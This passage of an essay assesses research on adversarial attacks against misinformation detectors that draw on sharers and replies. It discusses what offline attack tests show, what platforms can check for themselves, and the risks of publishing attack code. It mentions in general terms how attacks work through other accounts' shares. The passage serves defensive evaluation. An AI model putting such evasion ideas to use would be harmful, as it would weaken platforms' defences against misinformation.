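Researchers who design attacks can reply that they are looking for weaknesses in detectors, not predicting what attackers will do. Wang and colleagues describe misinformation detection as an arms race and say they want to "probe and enhance" detectors' robustness. An offline test can expose a weakness before anyone exploits it, whereas a real case is documented only after the damage has occurred.

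Test results are good evidence about a working platform if its detector shares the weakness tested and an attacker could make the same changes there. Anyone can share or reply to a public post, so the results for GAFSI and HMIA-LLM are a reason for concern about detectors that average over all sharers or replies. The evidence is weaker for attacks that rely on unusual powers, such as changing training labels or requesting 80,000 rankings. Those tests show that a model is sensitive to certain changes, but not that someone with a few hundred accounts could cause them.

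A platform can test a published attack without waiting for evidence of a real one. It can run the attack on a private copy of its detector, at its real threshold, and check whether its other systems would have removed the attacking accounts first. Outside researchers can't do this, so their tests are more useful as a list of things for platforms to check than as a measure of risk.

Because indirect attacks work through an account's other shares, Wang and colleagues advise platforms to monitor the accounts around a suspicious story as well as the story itself. They also recommend paying as much attention to seemingly good users as to bots, and using several different models, since none of the three they tested was robust in every setting. These suggestions are plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't test them.

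Publishing an attack also carries a risk, because attackers can read the same papers, and Wang and colleagues released their code as well. Publication probably does more good than harm if platforms fix the weakness, but a small fact-checking group that runs a published detector may have nobody to repair it.

An attack's failure offline is weak evidence that a detector is secure, since an attack adapted to that detector might succeed. Attackers' incentives could also change. Spammers poisoned Gmail's filter because it kept their messages from reaching their audience. If a graph-based detector began to block a large share of a campaign's posts, the campaign's operators would have a similar reason to study the detector.
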